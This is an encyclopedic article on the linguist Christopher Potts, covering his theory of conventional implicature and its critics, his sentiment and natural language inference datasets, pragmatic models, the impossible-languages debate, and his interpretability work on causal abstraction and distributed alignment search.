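# Christopher Potts: from linguistic pragmatics to interpretability research at Stanford

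## Career outline and the theory of conventional implicature

Christopher Potts is a professor of linguistics at Stanford University, with a secondary (courtesy) appointment in computer science. He became known in the early 2000s for a formal theory of conventional implicature, which is a commitment that comes from the meaning of a word or construction but is not part of the sentence's main assertion. Most of his later work is on computer models of language.

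Potts has worked in several fields. Semantics is the study of what words and sentences conventionally mean, and pragmatics is the study of how context and speakers' intentions add to what a sentence conveys. Much of semantics rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Natural language processing (NLP) is the building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. Interpretability, where Potts does much of his current research, is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

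### Education and posts

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Logic of Conventional Implicatures*, Potts (2003) says he got his start in linguistics studying under Paul Postal as an undergraduate at New York University. He says he owes his greatest intellectual debt to Geoffrey Pullum, his advisor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Most of the dates below come from Coursalytics' *Christopher Potts*, a copy of an old Stanford profile.

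| Dates | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1999 | BA in linguistics, New York University |
| 2000 | MA in linguistics, UC Santa Cruz |
| 2003 | PhD in linguistics, UC Santa Cruz (advisor: Geoffrey Pullum) |
| 2003–2009 | University of Massachusetts Amherst: assistant professor, then associate professor from 2008 |
| 2009–2016 | Stanford University: associate professor with tenure |
| 2016– | Stanford University: professor |
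| From 2013 | Director, Center for the Study of Language and Information, Stanford (end date uncertain) |
| In office October 2024 | Chair, Department of Linguistics, Stanford |

Potts's two leadership posts are hard to date exactly. He became director of the Center for the Study of Language and Information in 2013 and still held the post in February 2015, according to a UCSC notice. An undated Stanford Bio-X profile, *Christopher Potts*, also lists him as director, but it may be years old. He was department chair in October 2024, when his homepage, Stanford University's *Christopher Potts*, gave his title as "Professor and Chair". The word "chair" is missing from his title in Potts (2025), *Curriculum Vitae*, from November 2025, and from the July 2026 version of his homepage. His term as chair had probably ended by late 2025.

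Potts changed his methods around the time he moved to Stanford. The work that got him there was much more traditional, but in *Alumnus Report* he told his old department that much of his research now used quantitative corpus methods, meaning counts over large collections of text. Within a few years he was also co-teaching CS 224U, Stanford's course on natural language understanding.

### Grice's paragraph and Potts's definition

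In "Logic and conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice asked how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. His main answer was conversational implicature, which hearers work out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Potts gives an example in his survey of the field, *Into the conventional-implicature dimension* (2006). Someone asks what city Sam lives in, and the answer is "Well, I know he lives in France." A cooperative speaker would name the city if she could, so the hearer concludes that she doesn't know it. If the question had been what country Sam lives in, the same answer would not suggest that she doesn't know the city.

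Grice contrasted conversational implicature with what is conveyed by a sentence like "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker is committed to the view that bravery follows from being English. But Grice did not want to count that as part of what the speaker had strictly said, or to call the utterance false if bravery does not follow. The commitment comes from the word "therefore", not from reasoning about cooperation. Grice named it a conventional implicature and, after a single paragraph, returned to conversational implicature.

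In 1979 Lauri Karttunen and Stanley Peters built a logic that gave each expression two separate meanings. They applied Grice's term "conventional implicature" to what most linguists call presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, and many readers concluded that the two terms were interchangeable. When Potts taught a semantics class at Santa Cruz in 2002, he was unsure how to recognise a conventional implicature and, by his own account, did his best to dodge the students' questions. The students kept asking, and his dissertation grew out of his attempt to answer them. Oxford University Press published a revised version as *The logic of conventional implicatures* (2005).

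Potts went back to Grice's paragraph and drew four conditions from it:

1. Conventional implicatures are part of the conventional meaning of words.
2. They are commitments, so they give rise to entailments.
3. The speaker of the utterance is the one who makes the commitment.
4. They are logically and compositionally independent of the at-issue content, the main assertion, which a plain denial targets.

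The first two conditions exclude conversational implicatures. Someone who says that Eddie has three bicycles can add that he in fact has ten, but a speaker cannot take back a conventional implicature this way. The fourth condition excludes ordinary assertion.

Conventional implicatures are harder to distinguish from presuppositions, and Potts relies on two contrasts. First, a presupposition can repeat what the hearer already knows, but a phrase set off by commas should add something new. After "Lance is a cyclist", it is fine to add that a reporter had not realised he was one, but odd to continue with "Lance, the cyclist, battled cancer". Second, a presupposition is easier to deny after a report of someone's belief. A speaker can report that Sue thinks Sam's kangaroo is sick, then deny that Sam has a kangaroo. But after saying "Sue believes that Chuck, a confirmed psychopath, is a suitable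 babysitter", the speaker can't easily deny that Chuck is a psychopath.

Potts's examples, like his definition, departed from tradition. He proposed that no single word contributes both at-issue content and a conventional implicature. This excludes the textbook example, "but", because it also contributes the ordinary meaning of "and". He focused instead on two large classes of expressions, supplements and expressives, that Grice seems not to have had in mind. Supplements include appositives (phrases or clauses set off by commas that describe a neighbouring expression) and adverbs such as "unfortunately". Expressives are words that convey feeling, such as "damn", along with Japanese honorifics and insulting descriptions like "the idiot".

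### How the logic works

If a hearer replies "No, that's untrue" to the sentence "Maria, a surgeon, moved to Boston," the hearer is disputing the move, and everyone will assume the hearer accepts that Maria is a surgeon. Anyone who wants to challenge her profession has to do it indirectly, with something like "Well, yes, but she isn't a surgeon." Potts treats such replies as important evidence, because agreeing and objecting at the same time would make no sense if the sentence had only one meaning. The comparison with "Maria is a surgeon and she moved to Boston" supports him, because replying "True, but she isn't a surgeon" to that sentence is a contradiction.

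The two contents can also be true or false independently. If Maria moved to Boston but is a nurse, not a surgeon, the hearer has still learned something true about the move. So the sentence needs a pair of truth values, with all four combinations possible, and a sentence with more appositives needs more values.

To build this into a compositional theory, Potts uses types, the labels by which semanticists track which meanings can combine. Type *e* is for individuals and type *t* for truth values. A noun like "surgeon" has type ⟨e, t⟩: it is a function that takes an individual and returns true or false. Potts makes two copies of each basic type, an at-issue copy marked *a* and a conventional-implicature copy marked *c*. He then allows only two ways of forming functions from them:

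- If σ and τ are both at-issue types, ⟨σ, τ⟩ is an at-issue type.
- If σ is an at-issue type and τ is a conventional-implicature type, ⟨σ, τ⟩ is a conventional-implicature type.

With these rules, Maria's sentence goes together as follows. The dot separates two meanings that sit at the same point in the structure.

| Piece of the sentence | Meaning and type |
|---|---|
| Maria | maria : eᵃ |
| surgeon, as an ordinary noun | surgeon : ⟨eᵃ, tᵃ⟩ |
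| a surgeon, set off by commas | comma(surgeon) : ⟨eᵃ, tᶜ⟩ |
| Maria, a surgeon | maria : eᵃ • comma(surgeon)(maria) : tᶜ |
| moved to Boston | moved : ⟨eᵃ, tᵃ⟩ |
| the whole sentence | moved(maria) : tᵃ |

The pause marked by the commas has its own meaning, which converts "surgeon" from a function that returns an at-issue truth value into one that returns a conventional implicature. Potts's central rule, CI application, covers the next step. When a function of type ⟨σᵃ, τᶜ⟩ combines with an argument of type σᵃ, the argument passes up the tree unchanged, and the result of applying the function goes to the other side of the dot. "Maria" therefore still denotes a plain individual, and the last step combines it, as the subject, with "moved to Boston" as if the appositive were not there.

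Potts considered passing the surgeon claim further up the tree or keeping it in a separate store, but decided to leave it in place and interpret the whole tree at the end, including both the main assertion and the implicatures. The drawback is that the meaning of "Maria" is used twice, once for each claim. Several rival frameworks, including categorial grammar, forbid this because they allow each word's meaning to be used only once.

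The denial fails because neither type rule creates a function that takes a conventional implicature as its input. "Not", "if", "believe" and "say" all apply to at-issue truth values, so none of them can affect the claim that Maria is a surgeon. A speaker who says "It isn't true that Maria, a surgeon, moved to Boston" or "If Maria, a surgeon, moved to Boston, the hospital will miss her" is still committed to her being a surgeon.

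The gap also prevents one conventional implicature from commenting on another. Potts's evidence includes the sentence "I have to mow the fucking lawn, as my Dad said." This means that Dad said the lawn needed mowing, and can't mean that he reported the speaker's annoyance about it. Potts admits that such examples are only suggestive, since the absence of this kind of reading in the cases he tried doesn't show that no language could allow it.

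Potts placed the difference between the two kinds of content in the types, which belong to a formal language that stands between the sentence and its interpretation. The difference is apparently not in the information itself, because later sentences can pick up either kind. If "They fired Chuck, who spat on a coworker" is followed by "She sued him", "she" refers to the coworker mentioned in the appositive clause. Potts did not want to place the difference in syntax either, because the constructions are so varied. Richard Montague, who founded this style of semantics, had treated such a language as a convenience that could in principle be dropped. Potts considered it indispensable, and he argued that most of his colleagues also relied on one, whether or not they admitted it.

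### Expressives

"Damn" seems at first to fit the same pattern. Potts quotes a customer's complaint that the instructions for a new clothes dryer never mentioned "that the damn thing didn't come with an electric plug". The irritation is the customer's and was not in the instructions, even though "damn" appears in the report of what they failed to mention. Removing "damn" does not change the at-issue content.

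The word "damn" need not target the noun beside it. Someone who says "I have to mow the damn lawn" is probably annoyed by the chore, not the lawn. Potts therefore lets "damn" apply to the meaning of the whole clause, as a function from an at-issue proposition to a conventional implicature, although it is grammatically an adjective inside the noun phrase. He also noticed that expressives lack the four-way pattern of truth values. Speakers can be wrong about Maria's job, but Potts assumed that they can't be wrong about their own emotions, so the expressive half of the pair is never false. Even insincerity makes little difference, since using a racial slur is by and large a racist act whatever the speaker privately thinks.

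This observation sits badly with a theory in which "damn" and "a surgeon" contribute the same sort of content, and Potts changed his mind. Potts, in *The expressive dimension* (2007), describes expressives by a different set of properties:

- They have an immediate and powerful effect on the context.
- They are performative: uttering one does something, often something destructive.
- They reveal the perspective from which the speaker is talking.
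- Speakers struggle to paraphrase them.

Instead of a second proposition, he proposed expressive indices, which fix the emotional setting of a conversation. Expressive words change that setting. In his survey, Potts concluded that the 2005 logic still suits appositives, while expressives seem "fundamentally different" from descriptive meaning. He later argued in *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (2013) that some expressives, including "the damn dog" and "abso-freaking-lutely", make no compositional contribution and work only pragmatically, by putting the at-issue content in context, so analyzing them no longer requires the dissertation's type system.

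### Objections and replies

The philosopher Kent Bach had argued against the whole category of conventional implicature before Potts wrote about it. In "The myth of conventional implicature" (1999), Bach argued that the supposed examples are part of what the speaker says, and proposed a test based on indirect quotation. Suppose Marv says "Shaq is huge but he is agile." To report this fully, we have to use "but" and say that Marv said Shaq is huge *but* agile, because "and" would leave something out. If "but" belongs in a report of what Marv said, it is hard to maintain that its meaning isn't part of what he said.

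Potts accepts that this is a powerful case against the traditional examples, but replies that Bach's positive view supports him, since Bach also gave up the assumption that one sentence expresses one proposition. In his account, the remaining dispute is whether Grice's label suits the facts. That is fair up to a point, because Potts had already dropped "but" from his list, and the appositive in the babysitter sentence behaves quite differently from "but" when someone reports a belief. Bach's 2006 *Review of Christopher Potts, The Logic of Conventional Implicatures* credits Potts with examining conventional implicature "brilliantly and boldly".

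More damaging evidence came from cases where the commitment is not the speaker's. Patricia Amaral, Craige Roberts and E. Allyn Smith gave examples in a long critical review of the book in 2007. In one, a father reports that his son Monty "hates to mow the friggin lawn". The father loves yard work, so the feeling must be Monty's. In another, Joan hallucinates that she has a chip in her brain, and the speaker reports her belief that the chip, "which was installed last month", has a twelve-year guarantee. Listeners would not conclude that the speaker believes a chip was installed. Both examples contradict the third of Potts's four conditions, that the commitment is the speaker's.

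In *Perspective-shifting with appositives and expressives*, Harris and Potts (2009) concede that Potts's 2005 book was wrong to claim that appositives and expressives are always speaker-oriented. They then ask what shifts the perspective away from the speaker. One hypothesis is grammatical. A verb such as "believe" or "say" takes the content in its scope and attributes it to the verb's subject. The other is contextual. The surrounding discourse moves the hearer to someone else's point of view, and no such verb is required.

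Their first experiment tested these hypotheses against each other. The 32 participants, all but one of them undergraduates at UMass Amherst, read short contexts about someone whose outlook clearly differed from the speaker's. In one, the speaker worries that a roommate is becoming paranoid. The appositive came under a verb of saying in half of the target sentences (the roommate *told* the speaker to watch out for "the mailman, a possible government spy") but not in the other half (she *refused to talk* with the mailman, a possible government spy). Participants then chose whether the appositive expressed the speaker's view, the roommate's or both. Each participant saw one sentence from each of eight such pairs, mixed in with 32 other items.

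In the first experiment, participants strongly preferred to read the appositive as the roommate's view, whether or not the sentence contained a verb of saying. This is good evidence that an appositive can shift away from the speaker's perspective without such a verb, but the experiment used only eight pairs, all written to favour a shift, so it does not show how often shifts occur. A second experiment, with 16 items on epithets such as "the jerk", isolated one of the contextual factors that make shifted readings easier. The corpus study found that these readings are rare in ordinary text.

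Harris and Potts think the result saves most of the theory. Potts had added speaker-orientation separately from the types, by interpreting every part of the sentence against the speaker's view of the world. If context can substitute another person's view, the theory can keep its ban on operators taking conventional implicatures as input.

Sæbø (2011), in *Appositives in Modal Contexts*, argues that appositives are part of the main proposition after all. On his account, a shifted appositive is an ordinary presupposition that the hearer interprets within the other person's beliefs. This would undo Potts's separation of appositives from the main proposition, whereas Amaral, Roberts and Smith's examples had mainly weakened his claim that appositives express the speaker's own commitments. The experiment does not settle this dispute. It is evidence against the idea that a verb of saying is *necessary*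 for the shift, but when such a verb is present, as in Joan's case, both accounts yield the same reading.

Linguists also disagree about how strictly the two kinds of content stay apart. Karttunen and Peters's logic splits "Someone managed to pass the test" into the claims that someone passed and that someone tried hard. Both are true if one student struggles and fails while another passes easily, yet speakers judge the original sentence false in that case because they expect both claims to be about the same person. Critics took this "binding problem" as a reason to reject the approach. Potts calls it a feature, arguing that quantifiers like "someone" don't bind into appositives or honorifics, so a logic that prevents such binding is right for those constructions. He acknowledges that other linguists have since challenged those rigid predictions, and points to a 2007 system by Rick Nouwen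 that may help address the conflict.

*Redrawing Pragmasemantic Borders* (Griffiths 2015) gives an example that is a problem for the composition rule, CI application: "Mary is Polish, a country I hope to visit one day." The appositive describes Poland, but no word in the sentence refers to Poland. CI application needs an argument of the right type next to the appositive, and "Polish" is not one. Hearers still easily work out which country is meant, so at least some appositives depend on inference that the types alone do not provide.

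## Computational models of meaning, teaching and collaborators at Stanford

Potts came to computational work through expressives. Since speakers struggle to paraphrase words like "damn", he and his students at UMass looked for evidence in online reviews, where star ratings roughly record how the writers felt. Potts and Florian Schwarz reported in 2008 that exclamatives such as "what a" are most common in the worst and best reviews and least common in the middling ones. The phrase conveys strong feeling, and the context determines whether it is good or bad. With Noah Constant and Christopher Davis, they then applied the method to swear words and intensifiers in English, German, Chinese and Japanese.

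Engineers also use star ratings to train sentiment classifiers, programs that decide whether a text is favourable. When Potts arrived at Stanford in 2009, he co-taught a course on extracting sentiment from text with the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky. Two years later he worked with Andrew Maas and others on a collection of 50,000 labelled film reviews, which became a common benchmark.

### The Sentiment Treebank

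A sentiment label on a whole review doesn't show how its words combine. For example, "not very good" is unfavourable even though it contains "very good". To study such effects, Socher, Perelygin, Potts and four colleagues collected labels for every phrase in 11,855 sentences from film reviews for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They used a parser to split each sentence into nested phrases, and three crowdworkers rated each of the 215,154 phrases on a scale from very negative to very positive.

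The team also built a neural network that follows the sentence's parse. It represents each word as a list of numbers and combines the lists of two neighbours into one of the same length, which represents the phrase. It applies the same function at every branch until one list represents the whole sentence, predicting a rating at each step. This is compositionality in the sense of Potts's dissertation, except that the network learns its rule of combination from data.

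The network classified 85.4% of whole sentences correctly as positive or negative, up from about 80% for earlier systems. Negating positive sentences tested composition more directly. The network changed its classification of 71% of them, compared with 19% for a classifier that counts words and word pairs, though the test used only 21 sentences.

Whole-sentence accuracy turned out to be a poor measure of composition. In 2014 Yoon Kim reached 88.1% with a network that used no parse trees. A year later Mohit Iyyer and colleagues reached 86.3% with a network that averages the word representations and ignores word order. Most sentences in film reviews evidently contain enough strongly positive or negative words that a system can classify them from the words alone. The phrase labels remain useful for studying negation and contrast, but a high score on whole sentences does not show that a system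 handles either. The ACL Anthology, the field's official archive, records a 10-Year Test of Time award for the paper.

### Inference from photo captions

Potts's second major data set is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, wanted a collection large enough to train neural networks, since the main hand-labelled sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. They also wanted clearer labels, because older collections often didn't specify whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same sinking.

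They solved this by tying both sentences to one photograph. About 2,500 crowdworkers read captions without seeing the pictures and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The last is a contradiction because the same dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

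The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label. At least three of the five judgments agreed in 98% of these cases, and all five agreed in 58%. In the first tests, a classifier using words and pairs of words scored 78.2%, and a neural network scored almost the same, although neural networks had not been competitive on this task before. Potts lists an award for the paper as best new data set or resource at the 2015 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing.

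The workers' sentences contained patterns that let a classifier label many pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Workers who needed a false caption often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping, while those who needed a true one used general words like "outdoors".

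Models trained on SNLI also failed on easier material. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) introduced sentence pairs that differ by a single word or phrase, such as a man holding a saxophone and a man holding an electric guitar. Accuracy fell sharply for most of the systems tested, in one case from 88% to 66%. SNLI had made neural models of inference trainable, which was what its creators most needed, but high accuracy on it was weak evidence that those models could reason about meaning.

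### How "some" comes to mean "not all"

Both data sets concern semantics more than pragmatics. For pragmatics, Potts adopted the Rational Speech Acts model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. The model expresses Grice's account of conversational implicature mathematically. Potts taught a seminar with Frank in 2012 and another with Goodman in 2013.

Suppose Sam has read either all of the books or only some of them, and a listener considers the two equally likely. A speaker can say "Sam read some of the books" or "Sam read all of the books". The first sentence is literally true in both cases.

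1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each case a probability of 1/2. On hearing "all", this listener is certain that Sam read everything.
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to arrive at the truth. If Sam read only part, the speaker has to say "some". If Sam read everything, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time and "all" two thirds of the time.
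3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. The probability of "not all" after hearing "some" is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

So the probability of "not all" has risen from 50% to 75%, although "some" still has its ordinary meaning. The inference gets stronger if the speaker tries harder to be informative. For example, raising the scores in step 2 to the fourth power brings the probability to about 94%.

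The harder cases have "some" inside a larger construction. "Exactly one player hit some of his shots" literally means that one player hit at least one shot and the others missed everything. But it can also mean that exactly one player hit some *but not all* of his shots, even if the others hit all of theirs. Some linguists explain this second reading with a silent "only" in the grammar, because Grice's reasoning applies to whole utterances and this reading doesn't entail the literal one.

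Potts, Daniel Lassiter, Roger Levy and Michael Frank tested such sentences in "Embedded implicatures as pragmatic inferences under compositional lexical uncertainty" (2016). Participants saw how three basketball players had done and judged sentences with "every", "exactly one" and "no". Their answers showed that the second reading is available. The researchers explained this with a model in which the listener is unsure whether the speaker's "some" means "at least some" or "some but not all". The model computes the meaning of the whole sentence under each option, then gives more weight to the option that makes the speaker's choice of words more sensible.

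The model predicted the judgments well, and even better when only scalar words like "some" could take on narrower meanings. This weakens the argument that the second reading requires a silent "only". But it doesn't refute the grammatical account, since the model also lets the narrower meaning combine with the meaning of the rest of the sentence. The model's advantage is that it predicts how strongly people will prefer each reading.

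### Neural networks and understanding

Potts made his general argument for neural networks in "A case for deep learning in semantics" (2019), a reply to his former UMass colleague Joe Pater, who had called for closer ties between linguistics and neural network research. Potts extended the call to the study of meaning, on the grounds of learning, compositionality and word meaning. His own early work illustrates the argument from word meaning. In the analysis of "Maria, a surgeon, moved to Boston", the type ⟨e, t⟩ specifies how "surgeon" combines with other words, but nothing in the analysis distinguishes a surgeon from a nurse. Neural networks learn detailed representations of such words from the way people use them, though these representations are much harder to read than a formula.

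A year later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

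Potts took the opposite side in an October 2020 Medium essay, *Is it possible for language models to achieve language understanding?*, arguing that there was no compelling reason to think language models couldn't. In a 2023 webinar, *Beyond GPT-3*, he pointed out that a model's training sequences can include computer code, sensor readings and images as well as text, and that the model can learn how they relate to one another. This reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about text alone, but it means the claim applies to fewer systems.

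Bender and Koller's practical prediction has held up less well than their definition of meaning. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that long, coherent conversations with current models make it hard to maintain that they understand nothing. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can still deny that fluent behaviour is enough for understanding.

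### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a different objection in the *New York Times* in 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They argued that children have innate limits on the languages they can learn, so a system without such limits can't explain human language. The only experiment they cited was Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers's 2020 study of an older type of neural network.

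In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Potts was the senior author. The team altered an English corpus in various ways and trained five models from scratch on each version. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Tokens, in the table below, are the words and pieces of words that the model processes.

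| Languages | Change to English | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | Tokens in random order, in a fixed order for each sentence length, or scrambled within short stretches | Random order hardest, then fixed orders; the mildest shuffles came close to English |
| Reversals | All or part of the sentence runs backwards | Close to the unreversed control |
| Counting rules | A marker for singular or plural comes four words or tokens after the verb | Slightly harder than a marker right after the verb |

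English, or the control closest to it, was the easiest to learn in every group. The team examined the counting rules more closely because linguists often cite such rules as impossible. The models learned to count, but they predicted the marker best when it directly followed the verb. Interchange interventions, which swap activations between two inputs, showed that all three kinds of model tracked the subject's number in much the same way, though the control model learned to do so sooner. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to Potts's list.

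In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, the linguist Tim Hunter (2024) objects to the comparison behind the counting result. The control puts the marker next to the verb, while the impossible language puts it at a distance, so the models may have struggled with the distance rather than the counting. Linguists claim only that human languages place distant elements by grammatical structure and never by counting. Hunter suggests a fairer control that puts the marker after the verb's object, as in "He clean it s with a big red broom". The counting rule would give "He clean it with a big s red broom".

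Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, note that one of the two hardest languages was random, so there was no word order to learn. The other used a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. Any learner would find these hard. They think the result that matters is that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

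Results from other languages mostly support them. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on impossible, altered versions of each. In most cases it learned both versions equally easily, and sometimes it did better on the impossible one. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports some human-like biases across multiple languages, but finds that learning behaviour does not consistently separate real languages from impossible ones.

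Larger models narrow the gap further. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity was higher on the word-counting language than on its control by 33% in GPT-2, 13% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1% in a Qwen model with 14 billion. A fixed shuffle still raised the Qwen model's perplexity by 17%. But the larger models knew English before the researchers fine-tuned them, so the results show how readily a fluent model adapts but are weak evidence of what a new learner would find hard.

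Kallini and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which words that predict each other are close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, using artificial languages in which nearby symbols carry no information about the next one. GPT-2 learned all of them almost perfectly, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further away. The bias is therefore real, at least in these simple languages, but it only affects how fast GPT-2 learns.

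The 2024 experiments are good evidence against the claim that language models learn everything equally well, but much weaker evidence that the models share the specific limits linguists attribute to children. Potts's position has become more modest. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a research cycle of training models on matched pairs of languages, working out what biases the models have, and then changing the models so that they better separate possible languages from impossible ones. For example, reducing a model's near-perfect memory for earlier words might make it favour local patterns more, as people do. They accept that the hard part is saying exactly how a feature of the model corresponds to something in human cognition.

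### Search and prompting tools

Potts also works on practical systems with Omar Khattab and the computer scientist Matei Zaharia. Khattab and Zaharia published the search method ColBERT in 2020, and Potts co-authored its later versions. ColBERT stores a separate list of numbers for each token in a document, finds the best match for each token of the query, and adds up the match scores. This preserves more detail than one list per document, and the system can process the documents in advance. DSPy (2024) is a programming framework for systems that call language models. The programmer specifies each step's inputs and outputs and a way to score the results, and DSPy searches for prompts and examples that raise the score. GEPA, which the group presented at a 2026 conference, is a newer method for that search. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, describes what went wrong and rewrites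 the prompt, and GEPA keeps a varied pool of the best prompts. In the group's tests, it beat a standard reinforcement learning method with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

### Teaching and students

These projects informed CS 224U, Natural Language Understanding, which Potts taught with Bill MacCartney in most years from 2012 to 2021 and alone in 2022 and 2023. MacCartney had written his dissertation on natural language inference. The course covered word representations, sentiment, inference and methods for analysing neural networks, and students competed on shared tasks before doing a research project. By 2023 the assignments included question answering with retrieved documents. Stanford has offered an online professional version, XCS224U, since 2020. Potts also recorded a course podcast in 2022 and 2023, which he describes in *Selected talks* as a way to give students a sense of NLP researchers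 and how they think about the field.

In *Group*, Potts lists 19 former doctoral students for whom he was the primary advisor, three at UMass and 16 at Stanford. Several now run their own research groups.

| Student | PhD | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Harris | 2012, UMass linguistics | Faculty, UCLA |
| Sam Bowman | 2016, Stanford linguistics | Faculty, New York University; then Anthropic |
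| Masoud Jasbi | 2018, Stanford linguistics | Faculty, UC Davis |
| Lelia Glass | 2018, Stanford linguistics | Faculty, Georgia Tech |
| Elisa Kreiss | 2023, Stanford linguistics | Faculty, UCLA |
| Omar Khattab | 2024, Stanford computer science | Faculty, MIT |

Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who helped create both the Treebank and SNLI, co-advised Bowman and Zhengxuan Wu, who finished in 2026. The philosopher Thomas Icard co-advised Atticus Geiger, who graduated in 2023. Wu and Geiger became Potts's main partners in interpretability research.

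## Causal abstraction and the comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers often look for information inside a neural network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a sentence's subject is plural, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe succeeds on activations that have no effect on the output.

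Potts and his collaborators therefore test explanations by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Atticus Geiger led much of this work, and his main co-authors were Potts, Thomas Icard, Noah Goodman and Zhengxuan Wu. They took the underlying theory from research on causality. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger traces it to people analysing weather and brain data, for whom even basic experiments are difficult and expensive. Researchers studying a neural network, by contrast, can change any internal number and run the network again.

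### Interchange interventions

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed system when it correctly predicts how that system responds to interventions. To test for this in a neural network, researchers propose a simple model, guess which activations correspond to each of its variables, and then perform interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another.

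Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the proposed model first computes S = x + y and then S + z.

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations that supposedly hold S. In the simple model, S is 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), where the normal answer is 6, but insert the saved activations partway through.
3. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

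An output of 12 supports the model but is weak evidence on its own, because the network would also output 12 if the saved activations held y + z (1 + 11 = 12). Saving the activations from (4, 5, 9) instead would separate the two hypotheses, since x + y still predicts 12 but y + z predicts 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts.

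The 2021 experiments applied this to natural language inference, the task behind SNLI. They used pairs of artificial, logically complicated sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled 88% of the hardest test set correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network. The proposed causal model computes how matching parts of the two sentences relate, starting with single words and building up to the whole sentence.

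The team swapped activations between every two of 1,000 examples, making a million swaps for each location they tried. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap had the predicted result. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every variable, so it followed the causal model on part of the data. The older network's groups were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases in nearly every location, but the swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), reversed the procedure by training networks to match a chosen causal model.

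### Distributed alignment search

The early experiments assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show what this can miss. The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each of its two hidden neurons mixes both inputs:

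h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, giving a sum of 1.88. If h₁ stood for p, then inserting its value from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees fixes this, because the rotated coordinates are exactly p and q. Inserting the p coordinate from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) then gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer changes to "true".

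In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. DAS rotates the activations from both inputs, swaps some of the coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation step by step, without changing the network, to bring the outputs closer to the simple model's predictions.

The team tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. The natural solution is to decide whether each pair is equal and then compare the two results. DAS found an alignment with this solution that reached 100% IIA, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

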